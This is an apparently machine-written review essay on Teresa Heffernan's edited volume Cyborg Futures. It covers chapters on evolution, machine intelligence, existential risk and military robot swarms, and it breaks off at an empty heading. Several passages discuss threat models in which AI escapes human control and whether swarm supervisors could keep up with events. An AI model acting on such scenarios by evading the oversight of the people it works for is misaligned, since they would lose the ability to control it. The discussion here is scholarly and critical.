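# Cyborg Futures (2019), Teresa Heffernan's edited volume on artificial intelligence and robotics

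## The book, its editor, its contributors and its reception

*Cyborg Futures: Cross-disciplinary Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2019) is a collection of nine academic essays about intelligent machines and the stories people tell about them. Teresa Heffernan, a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Nova Scotia, edited the book and wrote two of its chapters. Her contributors include a biologist, a roboticist, anthropologists and scholars of literature and media. They all argue that myths, often taken from science fiction, and the interests of companies and armed forces distort what people believe about artificial intelligence (AI) and robots.

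Palgrave Macmillan published the e-book on 26 November 2019, the hardback on 6 December and a paperback on 17 January 2021. The book has 187 pages after the front matter. Heffernan's chapter on the film *Ex Machina* is fourteen pages long, so readers can expect essays that argue a position more than long empirical studies.

*Cyborg Futures* belongs to the series Social and Cultural Studies of Robots and AI. In its *Call for Proposals*, Palgrave Macmillan asks for books on how robots and AI, whether existing, predicted or imagined, affect the idea of what it is to be human. The call lists three series editors: Heffernan, Cathrine Hasse of Aarhus University and Kathleen Richardson, who wrote chapter 6 of the book. Heffernan therefore edited the book for a series she helped to run, and one of her contributors was a fellow series editor. This is common in academic publishing, but it makes the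 volume look more like the programme of a group of allies than a debate, and none of the nine chapter titles suggests a defence of the views under attack.

### Heffernan and the Halifax workshop

Heffernan came to AI late, after studying novels. Saint Mary's University's *Faculty & Staff* page lists *Post-Apocalyptic Culture* (2008), on modernism, postmodernism and the twentieth-century novel, and *Veiled Figures* (2016), on women, modernity and Orientalism, the Western habit of imagining the East as an exotic opposite. She had spent years on stories about the end of the world and stories that mark some people as other, and both often appear in talk about robots.

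Heffernan began turning to artificial intelligence and robotics in 2010. In *Teresa Heffernan*, a 2022 Saint Mary's University profile, she recalled reading scientific journals and finding that "people kept referencing fiction like it was prophetic". As a literary critic, she saw this as a mistake about what fiction is for. She then visited robotics laboratories in Japan and the United States, but was not persuaded by talk of machines becoming more human. By her account, the engineers meant more storage, more data, faster computing and better algorithms, which had little to do with human intelligence.

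Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council funded the project that followed, "Where Science Meets Fiction: Social Robots and the Ethical Imagination". A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression. As part of the project, Heffernan organised a free public workshop in Halifax on 31 March and 1 April 2017, which Saint Mary's University announced as "Cyborg Futures: Animal Life and Social Robots".

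The book almost certainly grew out of that weekend. The two share a name and an organiser, and the organisers' own report, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Cyborg Futures*, lists the same seven fields that the publisher later listed for the book: literary theory, digital culture, anthropology, sociology, environmental studies, robotics and evolutionary biology. Several of the speakers wrote for the book. Vikram Chandra, a novelist who has also worked as a programmer, apparently did not, though Heffernan cites his talk in her introduction. "Animal life" was dropped from the subtitle before publication but remains in the title of chapter 2.

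### What Heffernan says went wrong

In the abstract of her *Introduction* (2019), Heffernan writes that computer science and engineering have largely shaped the discussion of AI and robotics. She adds that corporate and military interests have steered it, transhumanist philosophy and libertarian politics have forged it, fiction has animated it, and the media have hyped it. (Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of body and mind.) The publisher's description repeats these claims and also accuses the industry of trading in illusions and distorted claims in the name of improving humanity's future.

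When Recursor.tv interviewed Heffernan for *Cyborg Futures*, just before the workshop, she said that computer scientists and engineers had directed the field almost alone, although it affects everyone, and that the ethical discussion so far had been "naive". As an example of commercial interest, she cited RoBoHoN, a small Japanese robot with big eyes and a high voice. Its owner pays for the machine, a data plan and insurance, while the robot, she said, collects information that makes companies richer.

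Heffernan makes the part of her argument about fiction most fully in *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction*, an essay for the publisher. She quotes Amit Singhal, a former vice-president at Google, saying that the *Star Trek* computer was becoming a reality, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon saying much the same about a computer one can talk to. She describes a firm, SciFutures, that hires fiction writers to promote "preferred" futures for clients such as Ford and Visa. She also discusses Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that promises to solve humanity's hardest problems with technology and teaches no literature, history or philosophy. One of its founders, Ray Kurzweil, wrote a book on the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. That book is among the five works Heffernan cites in her introduction to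 the volume, none of which is a technical paper on AI. The others are an essay by the playwright Karel Čapek, a novel by Don DeLillo, Chandra's talk and an article about the troubles of universities.

This evidence is enough to show that engineers and executives draw on science fiction and like to say so, but not that their predictions are false. When Bezos said in 2016 that the old dream of a computer to talk to was coming true, he was literally right. Neither people's reasons for believing a claim nor the money behind them settles whether it is true, so a critic who calls a claim about AI "illusory" has to look at the machines as well as the culture around them. Some chapters try to do that, and the book's case depends more on them than on the introduction.

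Heffernan could answer that the objection misses her point, since she does not deny that gadgets from novels sometimes get built. She complains that an executive who announces that fiction is coming true treats one future as settled and drops the questions the author invented the robot to explore. Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" from a Slavic term for forced labour, was about what factories do to people, and reading it as a product forecast loses that subject.

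In a later article, *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), Heffernan borrowed the critic Frank Kermode's distinction between fiction and myth. For Kermode, a myth is a fiction that people have stopped recognising as one, which makes it dangerous. When Heffernan writes about the myths that drive AI, she therefore means stories that people have mistaken for descriptions of reality, not just falsehoods.

### Why the book has "cyborg" in its title

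"Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism". Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960 for a human whom engineers would adapt to live in space, and it still literally means a being that is part organism and part machine. Cultural theorists use it more broadly. In the 1980s Donna Haraway, a feminist historian of science, used the cyborg to represent how entangled people and technology already are. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman treats Haraway's cyborg as a military icon that feminists could reclaim to think about close couplings of people and machines. Suchman describes the feminist research she draws on as both critical of received ideas about humans and technology and "reconstructive", meaning that it tries to replace those ideas with better ones.

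It may seem odd that a book so hostile to AI myths should carry this word, and odder that the publisher's description calls the entanglement of humanity and technology "inevitable". But the two positions support each other. The myth that Heffernan most wants to break is that of the machine as a separate being with a life of its own. If people and their tools always come bound up together, then behind any such machine there are owners, workers, data and a power supply, and somebody is answerable for what it does. In the 2022 profile Heffernan made the point with water, citing research from Texas Tech University that a typical data centre uses 3 to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of about 50,000 people. (The figure suits the very largest centres better than typical ones.)

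She applies the same reasoning to human beings in *Orga is not Mecha*, where she faults transhumanists for picturing a self that stands apart from nature and masters it. She also notes that the mob hunting down robots in the name of human purity in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) wears metal masks and rides motorbikes, and so is about as closely tied to machines as anyone in the film.

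Heffernan does not think that being joined to machines makes humans the same as them. A person with a pacemaker is a cyborg, for example, but the pacemaker is not a person. In an interview with Johnston (2024), in *JHI Circle of Fellows Spotlight*, she asked why the AI industry so often conflates animals, including humans, with machines, and she objected to talk of creativity or intelligence "in the absence of life".

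Heffernan's position is coherent but has two difficulties. Haraway meant her cyborg to unsettle the line between organism and machine, but Heffernan wants to use the figure while keeping that line fairly firm. Her argument from entanglement also works only against a strong notion of autonomy, in which a machine sets its own ends. In the weaker and more usual sense, autonomy is the ability to act without moment-to-moment human direction, and a machine can have that no matter how many people built it, own it and pay to run it.

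### The chapters and their authors

The library record for Heffernan's *Cyborg Futures* lists nine chapter titles but no chapter authors. Most of the names are certain from other sources. Those for chapters 3, 4 and 9 are probable, with Karen Asp's authorship of chapter 4 the least well documented. The table's one-line descriptions of chapters 4, 5, 6 and 8 are based on their full titles (the table omits chapter 5's long subtitle), and those of chapters 2, 3 and 9 are based on what their authors have argued elsewhere.

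| Chapter | Author | Discipline | Claim or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Teresa Heffernan | Literary theory | Engineers, business, the military, transhumanists, fiction and the media have skewed the debate about AI. |
| 2. Evolution Ain't Engineering: Animals, Robots, and the Messy Struggle for Existence | John Long | Evolutionary biology | Evolution does not work the way the technology industry says it does. |
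| 3. Demystifying the Intelligent Machine | Lucy Suchman (probable) | Anthropology of science and technology | Claims for intelligent, interactive machines come too easily and need slowing down. |
| 4. Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence, Ecology and Existential Risk: A Critique | Karen Asp (probable) | Probably environmental studies | A critique of ideas about AI autonomy and human extinction, with ecology in view. |
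| 5. Visions of Swarming Robots | Patrick Crogan | Media studies | Military and industrial forecasts of robot swarms involve stupidity as well as intelligence. |
| 6. The Business of Ethics, Robotics and Artificial Intelligence | Kathleen Richardson | Anthropology | The ethics of AI has become a matter of business. |
| 7. Fiction Meets Science: *Ex Machina*, Artificial Intelligence and the Robotics Industry | Teresa Heffernan | Literary theory | Literal readings of fiction mislead science. |
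| 8. Rossum's Mimesis | Jennifer Keating and Illah Nourbakhsh | Literary study; robotics | Čapek's robot-makers and mimesis, the building of machines by imitation. |
| 9. Race and Robotics | Louis Chude-Sokei (probable) | Literary and cultural studies | The history of technology is also a history of race. |

Two of the contributors know the field from the inside. Nourbakhsh is a working roboticist who worries, as Heffernan put it in 2017, about the direction of his own field and the concentration of capital in a few companies. Suchman spent twenty years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center before she moved to Lancaster University. She writes in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021) that she has followed the figure of the intelligent machine since the 1980s.

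Richardson learned about robotics as an anthropologist studying the people who do it. In an earlier book, she traced the robot from the "worker" of the 1920s to the "social" companion of the 2000s and examined fiction's role in what roboticists built. She also founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots. Chude-Sokei was born in Nigeria, grew up partly in the Caribbean and teaches in the United States. According to poco.lit.'s *Race and Technology* (2023), he is a scholar of Black literature who came to technology through a love of science fiction and music.

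### Reception

A search for *Cyborg Futures* found booksellers' and library pages but no reviews in academic journals and no citation figures. At least one related book from the same year did receive a journal review. *Surrogate Humanity*, by Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, is about race, robots and the politics of technological futures, and Balfour (2021) reviewed it in *Cultural Studies* in the four-page *Review of An Intersectional Analysis of our Robotic Future*. One comparison proves little, and journals tend to review books with a single argument rather than edited collections.

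The easiest later use of the book to document is Heffernan's own. In *Orga is not Mecha*, she cites chapter 7 in a footnote as an earlier statement of the trouble with reading fiction literally, and then uses the same argument against the AI leaders who warned in May 2023 that their technology might cause human extinction. In the same footnote, she credits the scholar Isabella Hermann with making a similar point in 2023 about *Ex Machina* and *A.I.* This is some evidence that the idea was circulating outside Heffernan's circle, but it doesn't show that Hermann got it from the book.

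The University of the West of England, Crogan's employer, entered his chapter, *Visions of Swarming Robots* (2019), in the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades research at British universities. It was entered under communication, cultural and media studies. Universities choose what they enter, so his employer evidently thought well of the chapter. The assessors' opinion of it is unknown because the exercise publishes grades for whole submissions, not single works.

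The series has continued. Palgrave Macmillan's *About this book series* page lists volumes from 2022 and 2023 on algorithmic methods in the Iraq War, critiques of AI from the social sciences, and responsible AI in Africa. Heffernan told Johnston in 2024 that she was writing a book of her own, *Where AI Meets Fiction*.

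## The chapters on evolution, machine intelligence and existential risk

Heffernan's introduction mostly explains why people might hold exaggerated beliefs about AI. Chapters 2, 3 and 4 address these beliefs more directly, especially the expectation that machine intelligence will keep improving until it escapes its makers' control. Heffernan attributes that expectation to transhumanists such as Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Long draws on biology to challenge it, Suchman draws on years of watching people use machines, and chapter 4 critiques the fears that go with it.

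### Long on evolution and its limits

John Long, a biologist at Vassar College, builds robotic fish to study how real ones evolved. He opens the abstract of chapter 2 with a complaint from the 1872 edition of Darwin's *Origin of Species*: "Great is the power of steady misinterpretation." Long objects to the misinterpretation that evolution produces perfection. He argues that natural selection picks the best of the available options, but physics and genetics keep those options few and force trade-offs between them, so the winners are only good enough. Chance also matters, so nobody can fully predict what will evolve, but Long thinks we can know in advance that any animal or machine that evolves will have limits.

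People easily underrate the chance part, and a standard result in population genetics gives a feel for it. (The numbers here are an illustration and not Long's own.) Suppose one animal in a large population carries a new mutation with a 1% advantage, so that it leaves 1.01 copies in the next generation, on average, where an ordinary gene leaves one. If the number of copies varies at random in the usual way (a Poisson distribution), there is a 36% chance that the mutation leaves no copies at all and vanishes at once. Let *p* be the chance that it escapes extinction and spreads, and *s* its advantage. The mutation dies out only if the line of every copy dies out, which gives

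$$1-p=e^{-(1+s)p}$$

For small *s*, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*, or 2% in this case. The population therefore loses this useful mutation about forty-nine times out of fifty. Nearly all of the risk comes early, because the chance of losing every copy falls to about 2% once 200 exist.

Long's abstract mentions evolution in the robotics laboratory, and his reference list includes an experiment on tail stiffness in swimming robots that he and his colleagues published in 2006. They wanted to know why early fish evolved backbones. The ancestors of vertebrates had a notochord, a flexible rod without bones, and Long explains in *If Darwin Designed Robots* that adding vertebrae makes it stiffer. The team hypothesized that a stiffer body let the animals swim faster and so find more food.

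*Telescopes on the past* (2015), a review of Long's book *Darwin's Devices*, describes the experiment. The team built small swimming robots called Tadros, short for "tadpole robots", each with a flapping tail and an artificial notochord whose stiffness depended on simulated genes. The robots swam in a tank towards a light that stood in for food, and the researchers scored each one's performance. A computer program then bred the next generation's genes from the best performers. The researchers made new notochords to match, fitted them to the same robots and repeated the trials. Ten generations took about 120 trials and 360 notochords.

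The team expected the backbones to get stiffer with each generation, but they did not do so consistently. Feeding performance sometimes fell, even though selection rewarded it, and sometimes improved as stiffness decreased. The reviewer calls this falsification, but warns that faulty apparatus or a wrong side assumption can produce a bad result as easily as a wrong hypothesis can. Part of the explanation is probably the trade-off Long describes in his robots, in which a stiffer backbone increases speed and acceleration but eventually reduces manoeuvrability. Chance probably contributed too, because people had to build the robots by hand, which kept the population small.

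Long's argument is a convincing correction to loose talk about evolution, but it is much less clear that it applies to current AI, because engineers don't breed language models by natural selection. They train them by gradient descent, a procedure that works out which way to nudge each of the billions of adjustable numbers in a network to reduce the error, and then nudges them all together. An engineer who finds a 1% improvement can keep it and copy it to every machine, whereas a mutation with the same advantage would be lost forty-nine times out of fifty. Intermediate designs also don't have to survive in the wild, and engineers can scrap a dead end and borrow from someone else's design. Long's argument relies heavily on chance and a limited set of options, and both constrain systems that people design and train far less.

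Physical trade-offs do carry over to AI, since computation takes energy, time and money. So does settling for what suffices, since training produces whatever scores well, which may not be what the designers intended. Unpredictability carries over too, but it makes it harder to be reassuring about AI, because a machine that can surprise its makers is harder to declare safe. *Telescopes on the past* concludes from the Tadros that people have to run experiments to find out what a machine can do, even when they wrote its program themselves.

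Intelligence can also have limits without those limits being low. The human brain is an imperfect product of natural selection, full of compromises, yet it still gave one species power over nearly all the others. The main worry about superintelligence depends only on machines becoming better than humans at the things that matter, so an argument that machines can't be perfect doesn't refute it.

### Suchman on machines that look intelligent

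Suchman cites chapter 3, "Demystifying the Intelligent Machine", as her own work in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, which removes the doubt about who wrote it. She cites it on the role of gender in Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. Turing introduced the test, usually described as a machine trying to pass for a human in conversation, with a game in which an interrogator tries to tell a man from a woman. The rest of her argument has to come from her parallel writings rather than the chapter. The fullest of these is *Talk with Machines, Redux*, a 1986 conference paper published with a new afterword.

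In 1986 Suchman was working at Xerox among researchers trying to build machines that could hold a conversation, which she called "a preposterous enterprise on the face of it". Her starting point was ELIZA, a family of programs Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Some people who typed messages to ELIZA believed for a while that a colleague was answering. Weizenbaum denied that the program was intelligent, because he knew that it ran on "a mere collection of procedures". He worried about how readily users found sense in its output.

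Suchman connects this with work by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had students ask a counsellor for advice and studied how they made sense of the replies. The replies were yes-or-no answers that Garfinkel had chosen at random, but the students still found them meaningful. People make sense of one another in this way all the time, which is how they follow ordinary conversation despite its many gaps and half-finished sentences. But with a machine, the user may be supplying most of the intelligence.

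In her own study, Suchman examined a large photocopier with a computerised "expert" that displayed instructions on a screen. The designer had assumed that a user's actions follow a plan, and that the machine could identify what the user was doing by recognising that plan. Suchman filmed people using the copier for the first time. She had them work in pairs because two people working together talk about what they are trying to do. She sorted each transcript into four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designer's reasons for displaying it.

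The copier could detect almost nothing that made its users understandable. They read instructions aloud, asked each other questions and explained what they thought had gone wrong. The copier registered button presses and the movement of paper in and out of trays, so it received their actions, in Suchman's phrase, "through a pin-hole". When a user pressed the expected button for an unexpected reason, the copier carried on with the plan and the users had to work out what had happened. Suchman concluded that people and machines have very unequal means of making sense of the situation they share.

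Decades later, in a conversation with the AI Now Institute, Suchman made a similar argument about robots. She said they have succeeded in closed environments that people arranged to suit them, such as assembly lines. Even an Amazon warehouse, which looks automated, depends on workers to do the tasks the machines don't and to handle what goes into and comes out of them. Anyone who looks only at the robot will give it credit for results that also depend on the staff and the layout of the building. Heffernan borrows a similar point from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, that translation software depends on the work of millions of human translators, many of whom it then put out of a job.

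This is a good way to study a machine, but Suchman's forecasts have held up less well. In the 2021 afterword she wrote that her original argument still held and that there had been "notably little progress" towards systems capable of social interaction. Within two years millions of people were talking to ChatGPT. Chatbots now ask users what they meant and revise their answers when a user objects. Weizenbaum and Suchman saw the lack of this ability to expose and repair misunderstandings as the great limit on ELIZA. Suchman could reply that a chatbot still receives only what somebody types, says or shows to it, and that users still interpret much of its output charitably. Both points are true, but chatbots can take in much more from users than earlier systems could, and she had described the limits as "enduring".

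### Existential risk and the place of ecology

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. This account of chapter 4 is based only on its title, which shows that the author is critical and thinks ecology matters to the subject, but not which writers the chapter criticises or how the argument runs. Heffernan's introduction discusses the same subject and is the best available guide to the book's position.

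Heffernan criticizes the institutes that study existential risk from AI, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Many of their founders and funders are transhumanists who hope that the same technology will transform humanity for the better, so she compares them to foxes guarding a chicken coop. She also thinks that arguing over a distant catastrophe or paradise distracts people from what the industry is already doing, such as harvesting personal data, building near-monopolies and filling landfills with toxic electronic waste.

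Her deeper objection is ecological. She accuses AI enthusiasts of imagining people as masters of the cosmos when they are animals that depend on a planet. Industry is driving species to extinction while it builds robots, and people who think of animals as machines may come to believe that engineers can replace the lost species. Her example is the battery-powered robotic bee, which she says could never replace bee populations.

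Other critics have made similar arguments. In *The end of man one more time* (University of Minnesota Press, 2018), the media theorist Joanna Zylinska suggests that androids and cyborgs have returned to the screen partly in response to climate change and extinction, with the machine standing in for a planetary crisis. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods wrote a book against existential-risk thinking, *Calamity Theory*. According to The Good Robot, they object that transhumanists rank human intelligence above every other species and treat genocides as less important than mass extinctions. Schuster and Woods would rather reduce risk through cooperation and work on social and ecological problems.

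Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) come closer to testing these complaints systematically. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers, which they read closely. Many of the papers described AI in human terms, some defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, and few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. For example, Bareis and colleagues cite Harvey's *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024) for the idea that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality, though Harvey also holds that AI research so far has overwhelmingly produced tools. The views the critics object to therefore do appear in the literature. But Bareis and colleagues note that books, blogs and other work without peer review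 dominate this debate, and their method excludes all of that work, including much of the most careful writing on the subject.

Some researchers who study catastrophic risk do consider ecology. Baum and Owe (2023), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, ask environmental ethicists for help in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, citing AI's energy use and its possible value for environmental protection. Concern about existential risk from AI is also much older than the institutes that study it. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Turing, who warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to "take control".

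### Danger without a will

The usual reply to critics who say that machines have no will, self or desires is that this makes little difference to the danger. YHouse's *Symbiotic AI* (2018) quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking: "The real risk with AI isn't malice, but competence." A system that is very good at reaching its goals will do harm if the goals are wrong, whether or not it has any inner life. People often confuse the risk from competence with the risk from a machine having a will. *Symbiotic AI* itself introduces the quotation as a warning about what happens "once AI develops a will of its own", which is not what Hawking said.

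Long's robots illustrate the difference. A Tadro doesn't want food, but it steers its tail to reach the light, using a sensor, a motor and a program that connects them. Long, one of Heffernan's own contributors, calls such robots autonomous in the weaker sense that they sense the world, move, and sense the results of moving without a human controller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* likewise defines AI by behaviour that helps a system to reach its goals, without reference to a will.

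Some writers defend the stronger sense of autonomy. Wheeler (2020), in *Autonomy*, describes the nightmare of superintelligence as one in which a machine generates its own goals and interests, and asks what it would take for a machine to be autonomous in that way. Showing that no such machine could exist would not rule out every route to disaster. Wheeler thinks a different class of AI system is arguably the more pressing concern, and the commonly cited dangers that Vold and Harris examine include a race between AI developers, which requires ambitious people but not a machine with its own goals.

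According to this reply, ecological concerns also support the worry about machine intelligence. Bostrom and others have argued that almost any large goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire energy and materials, which living things also need. A machine indifferent to rivers or bees would be dangerous to them without being hostile, much as a careless mining company is.

The reply doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely. A catastrophe would require a system with a bad goal, wide abilities and access to real equipment, and the people in charge would have to fail to stop it. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely because of the physical constraints a superintelligent system would first have to overcome, and that researchers would probably have several chances to step in along the way. This is a better argument than the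 one about will because it depends on how hard particular obstacles are to overcome, which people can investigate.

### The illusion of autonomy in 2026

In the abstract of her introduction, Heffernan says her contributors expose "the illusion of AI autonomy," among other things. She combines several claims in this phrase. One is that companies hide the human work behind their machines. Another, which follows from her picture of owners and tools, is that people decide what the machines are for. She also writes that AI covers a "very limited range" of intelligence, and describes the technology as unambiguous instructions applied to data. In the autumn of 2026, two results in mathematics and computer science showed that these claims need to be judged separately.

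The earlier one concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so as to satisfy a large set of conditions, each involving three of the variables. With 60 variables, there are more than a billion billion combinations. Computer scientists had long assumed that every method for solving 3-SAT must take exponentially longer as the list grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a method that beats that limit, and reports that an internal version of the company's AI model, Claude, found the core of the algorithm with no human input. A rival company, OpenAI, released its own refutation the same month with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

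Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude and said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

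This refutes the claim about limited competence. The instructions that run a neural network don't contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and no programmer could have put one there, so saying that a computer only follows instructions doesn't rescue the claim. Suchman's argument about ELIZA also fails here, because a sympathetic reader can find understanding in a chatbot's small talk but can't make a false proof pass a mechanical check. The 3-SAT result is also a reason to be wary of arguing from limits in general, because experts had inferred that limit largely from their own failure to beat it.

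Suchman's remarks about closed worlds hold up better. Mathematics in Lean is about as closed as a world can be, with fixed rules and automatic proof checking, so by her account machines should do well there. The two results show that a closed world can contain some of the hardest problems people have ever set themselves, though neither proves that a robot could run a hospital ward.

Heffernan's point about hidden labour also holds. Claude's training drew on mathematics that people had written down over centuries, Riemann supplied the conjecture, and other people built Lean and the computers. Human mathematicians also rely on their predecessors, and nobody calls their proofs an illusion for that reason. The labour matters for deciding who deserves credit and pay and who is responsible for any harm, but it doesn't limit what the machine can do.

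She is also right about goals, at least in these two cases. Mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and computer scientists had set the 3-SAT problem, so neither result involved a machine choosing its own ends. But finding an algorithm with no human input is a very clear example of autonomy in the weaker sense. Alpöge's account is perhaps the more troubling of the two for Heffernan's position, because the human share of the work shrank during a single project. By his account, he steered the approach at first and then fell behind as the proof neared completion. Lean could check the proof, but people who give an AI a goal in business or war have no comparable way to check the result.

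## The chapters on robot swarms in war and on corporate interest in ethics

In chapter 5, *Visions of swarming robots*, the media scholar Patrick Crogan examines American plans to fight wars with large groups of cooperating robots. He focuses less on the weapons than on the reports written to persuade politicians and generals to buy them. His main target is *The Coming Swarm*, which Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, wrote in 2014 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2014) announced it as a set of vignettes about robots in the air, on land and at sea, with recommendations for the Pentagon.

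### Stiegler on thinking with tools

Crogan takes his theory from Bernard Stiegler, a French philosopher of technology. Stiegler holds that people think with knowledge and habits they got from others, much of it through objects such as books and tools. He builds on the palaeoanthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who argued that humans evolved by shifting some of the body's work onto objects. Sharpened flints replaced some biting and scratching, and much later books replaced some remembering.

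Stiegler also reinterprets Aristotle, who described three kinds of soul. The vegetative soul feeds and reproduces, the sensitive soul perceives and moves, and the noetic soul reasons. Stiegler treats the three as modes that a single being moves between, although Aristotle seems to be ranking plants, animals and humans. A person can always reflect but does so only some of the time, and otherwise relies on habit and reflex. For example, someone driving a familiar route may hardly think about it until a road closure forces them to.

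On this view there is no purely human intelligence to protect from machines, so Crogan does not object to automation as such. He cites the fighter pilot M. Shane Riza, who opposes the trend towards automated war but describes how much his own aircraft already does for him. Crogan cares about which combination of people and machines leaves room for reflection. He also refuses to excuse cruelty as animal nature. He sees both a massacre with machetes and a killing by drone from another continent as lapses by beings capable of better.

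### Ants as a model for armies

In swarming, many simple units coordinate by following local rules, without a central controller. It is a standard case of emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that none of its parts does alone. Crogan's example is how ants find food. An ant marks its path with scent, and other ants tend to follow the trail and strengthen it. If two routes lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one return sooner, so its scent builds up faster.

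Around 1990 the biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues found that a simple rule fitted the choices of Argentine ants. If *A* ants have already taken one branch and *B* the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first branch is about

$$P_A=\frac{(20+A)^2}{(20+A)^2+(20+B)^2}$$

Suppose 60 ants have taken the short branch and 30 the long one. The next ant then takes the short branch 72% of the time. Once 600 have taken the short branch and 300 the long one, that rises to 79%. This is well above the short branch's two-thirds share of past traffic, so the imbalance grows until almost every ant takes the shorter route, even though no ant has compared the two.

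From the 1980s, some AI researchers tried to build intelligence from the bottom up in this way, and military analysts followed. In *Swarming and the future of conflict*, written for the RAND Corporation in 2000, Arquilla and Ronfeldt define swarming as a deliberately structured way to strike from all directions. Crogan finds them inconsistent because they warn, without giving a reason, that military swarming cannot closely follow animal swarming, but then compare German submarines with wolves and say that ants made war long before humans did. He thinks such metaphors make war look like biology, although people choose it.

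A metaphor can suggest a useful design without making anyone believe that soldiers are ants. But Scharre (2015) notes in *Commanding the Swarm* that an ant colony may need many rounds of trial and error to find its best route. Wrong turns do a colony little harm, but some errors by armed robots learning this way would harm people, which supports Crogan's case.

*The Coming Swarm* recommends moving from direct human control to having people supervise the mission "at command level" while the machines manoeuvre by themselves. Scharre argues that large numbers of cheap robots can exhaust an enemy's expensive defences and react faster than any human crew. In Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he said that people should think about accomplishing the mission while robots carry out separate tasks within it.

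### Why Crogan calls the plan stupid

Crogan first objects that the plan neglects civilians. In a talk on the report, Scharre showed simple animated maps of robot boats swarming an approaching enemy and land robots clearing the way for armoured vehicles. The maps had no villages, farmers or bus trips to weddings. According to Crogan, the report has no substantial discussion of how a swarm would tell fighters from civilians, although American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia had made that question notorious. In "signature strikes", the United States attacked unidentified people because of patterns in surveillance data about them, and the White House counted any man of military age in the strike zone as a combatant.

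The report also leaves out a dispute within the armed forces. David Kilcullen, a former adviser to General David Petraeus in Iraq, and other supporters of counterinsurgency believe that an occupying army has to win over the local population, which is hard to do with drones overhead. Since these arguments were public, Crogan calls the omission "a kind of voluntary stupidity". Scharre supports this criticism inadvertently in *Commanding the Swarm* when he praises the paratroopers scattered over Normandy in 1944 and suggests that an order like "shoot anyone not dressed like you" can convey a commander's intent, since that order would also apply to civilians.

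Crogan's other criticism draws on Stiegler. Soldiers learn from experience who is a threat, whom to believe and when to hold fire, and armies turn these lessons into doctrine. If robots do most of the fighting, fewer people will learn those lessons. In a footnote, Crogan discusses an old example from the ethics of war, in which a soldier catches an enemy washing and decides not to shoot. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argues that the soldier refuses because he asks himself, "What will I become?" A person supervising icons on a map would rarely have reason to ask that question.

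This is plausible, but Crogan gives no evidence that soldiers' judgment has declined where machines have taken over. Humans also have a poor record of restraint in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot, which feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge, might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Crogan's best answer would be that somebody still has to notice when the rules don't fit the situation.

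Crogan ends with a question about emergencies that develop too fast for people to follow: "how will the supervising human controllers know what is happening" in time to decide? It is a good question, but its premise comes from Scharre, whom he is criticising. In *The Coming Swarm*, Scharre warned of "flash wars", in which autonomous systems on opposing sides set each other off, and wanted people to stay involved in the most critical decisions, particularly on the use of force. Crogan quotes the passage at length and treats it as a weakness in the report's reasoning. Yet he concludes as though Scharre wanted to leave killing to the machines, which the passage does not support.

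*Commanding the Swarm* is also evidence against that reading. Scharre describes four ways to run a swarm: a central planner, a hierarchy of squad leaders, voting among the robots, and ant-like emergence. He admits that a fully decentralised swarm would be harder to control and suggests that one person might be assigned to approve the use of force. Scharre saw the danger, so it is unfair to call him "stupid". The word is a little less unfair to his plan, which leaves the danger to a supervisor without explaining how that person could cope.

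### Swarms and supervision by late 2026

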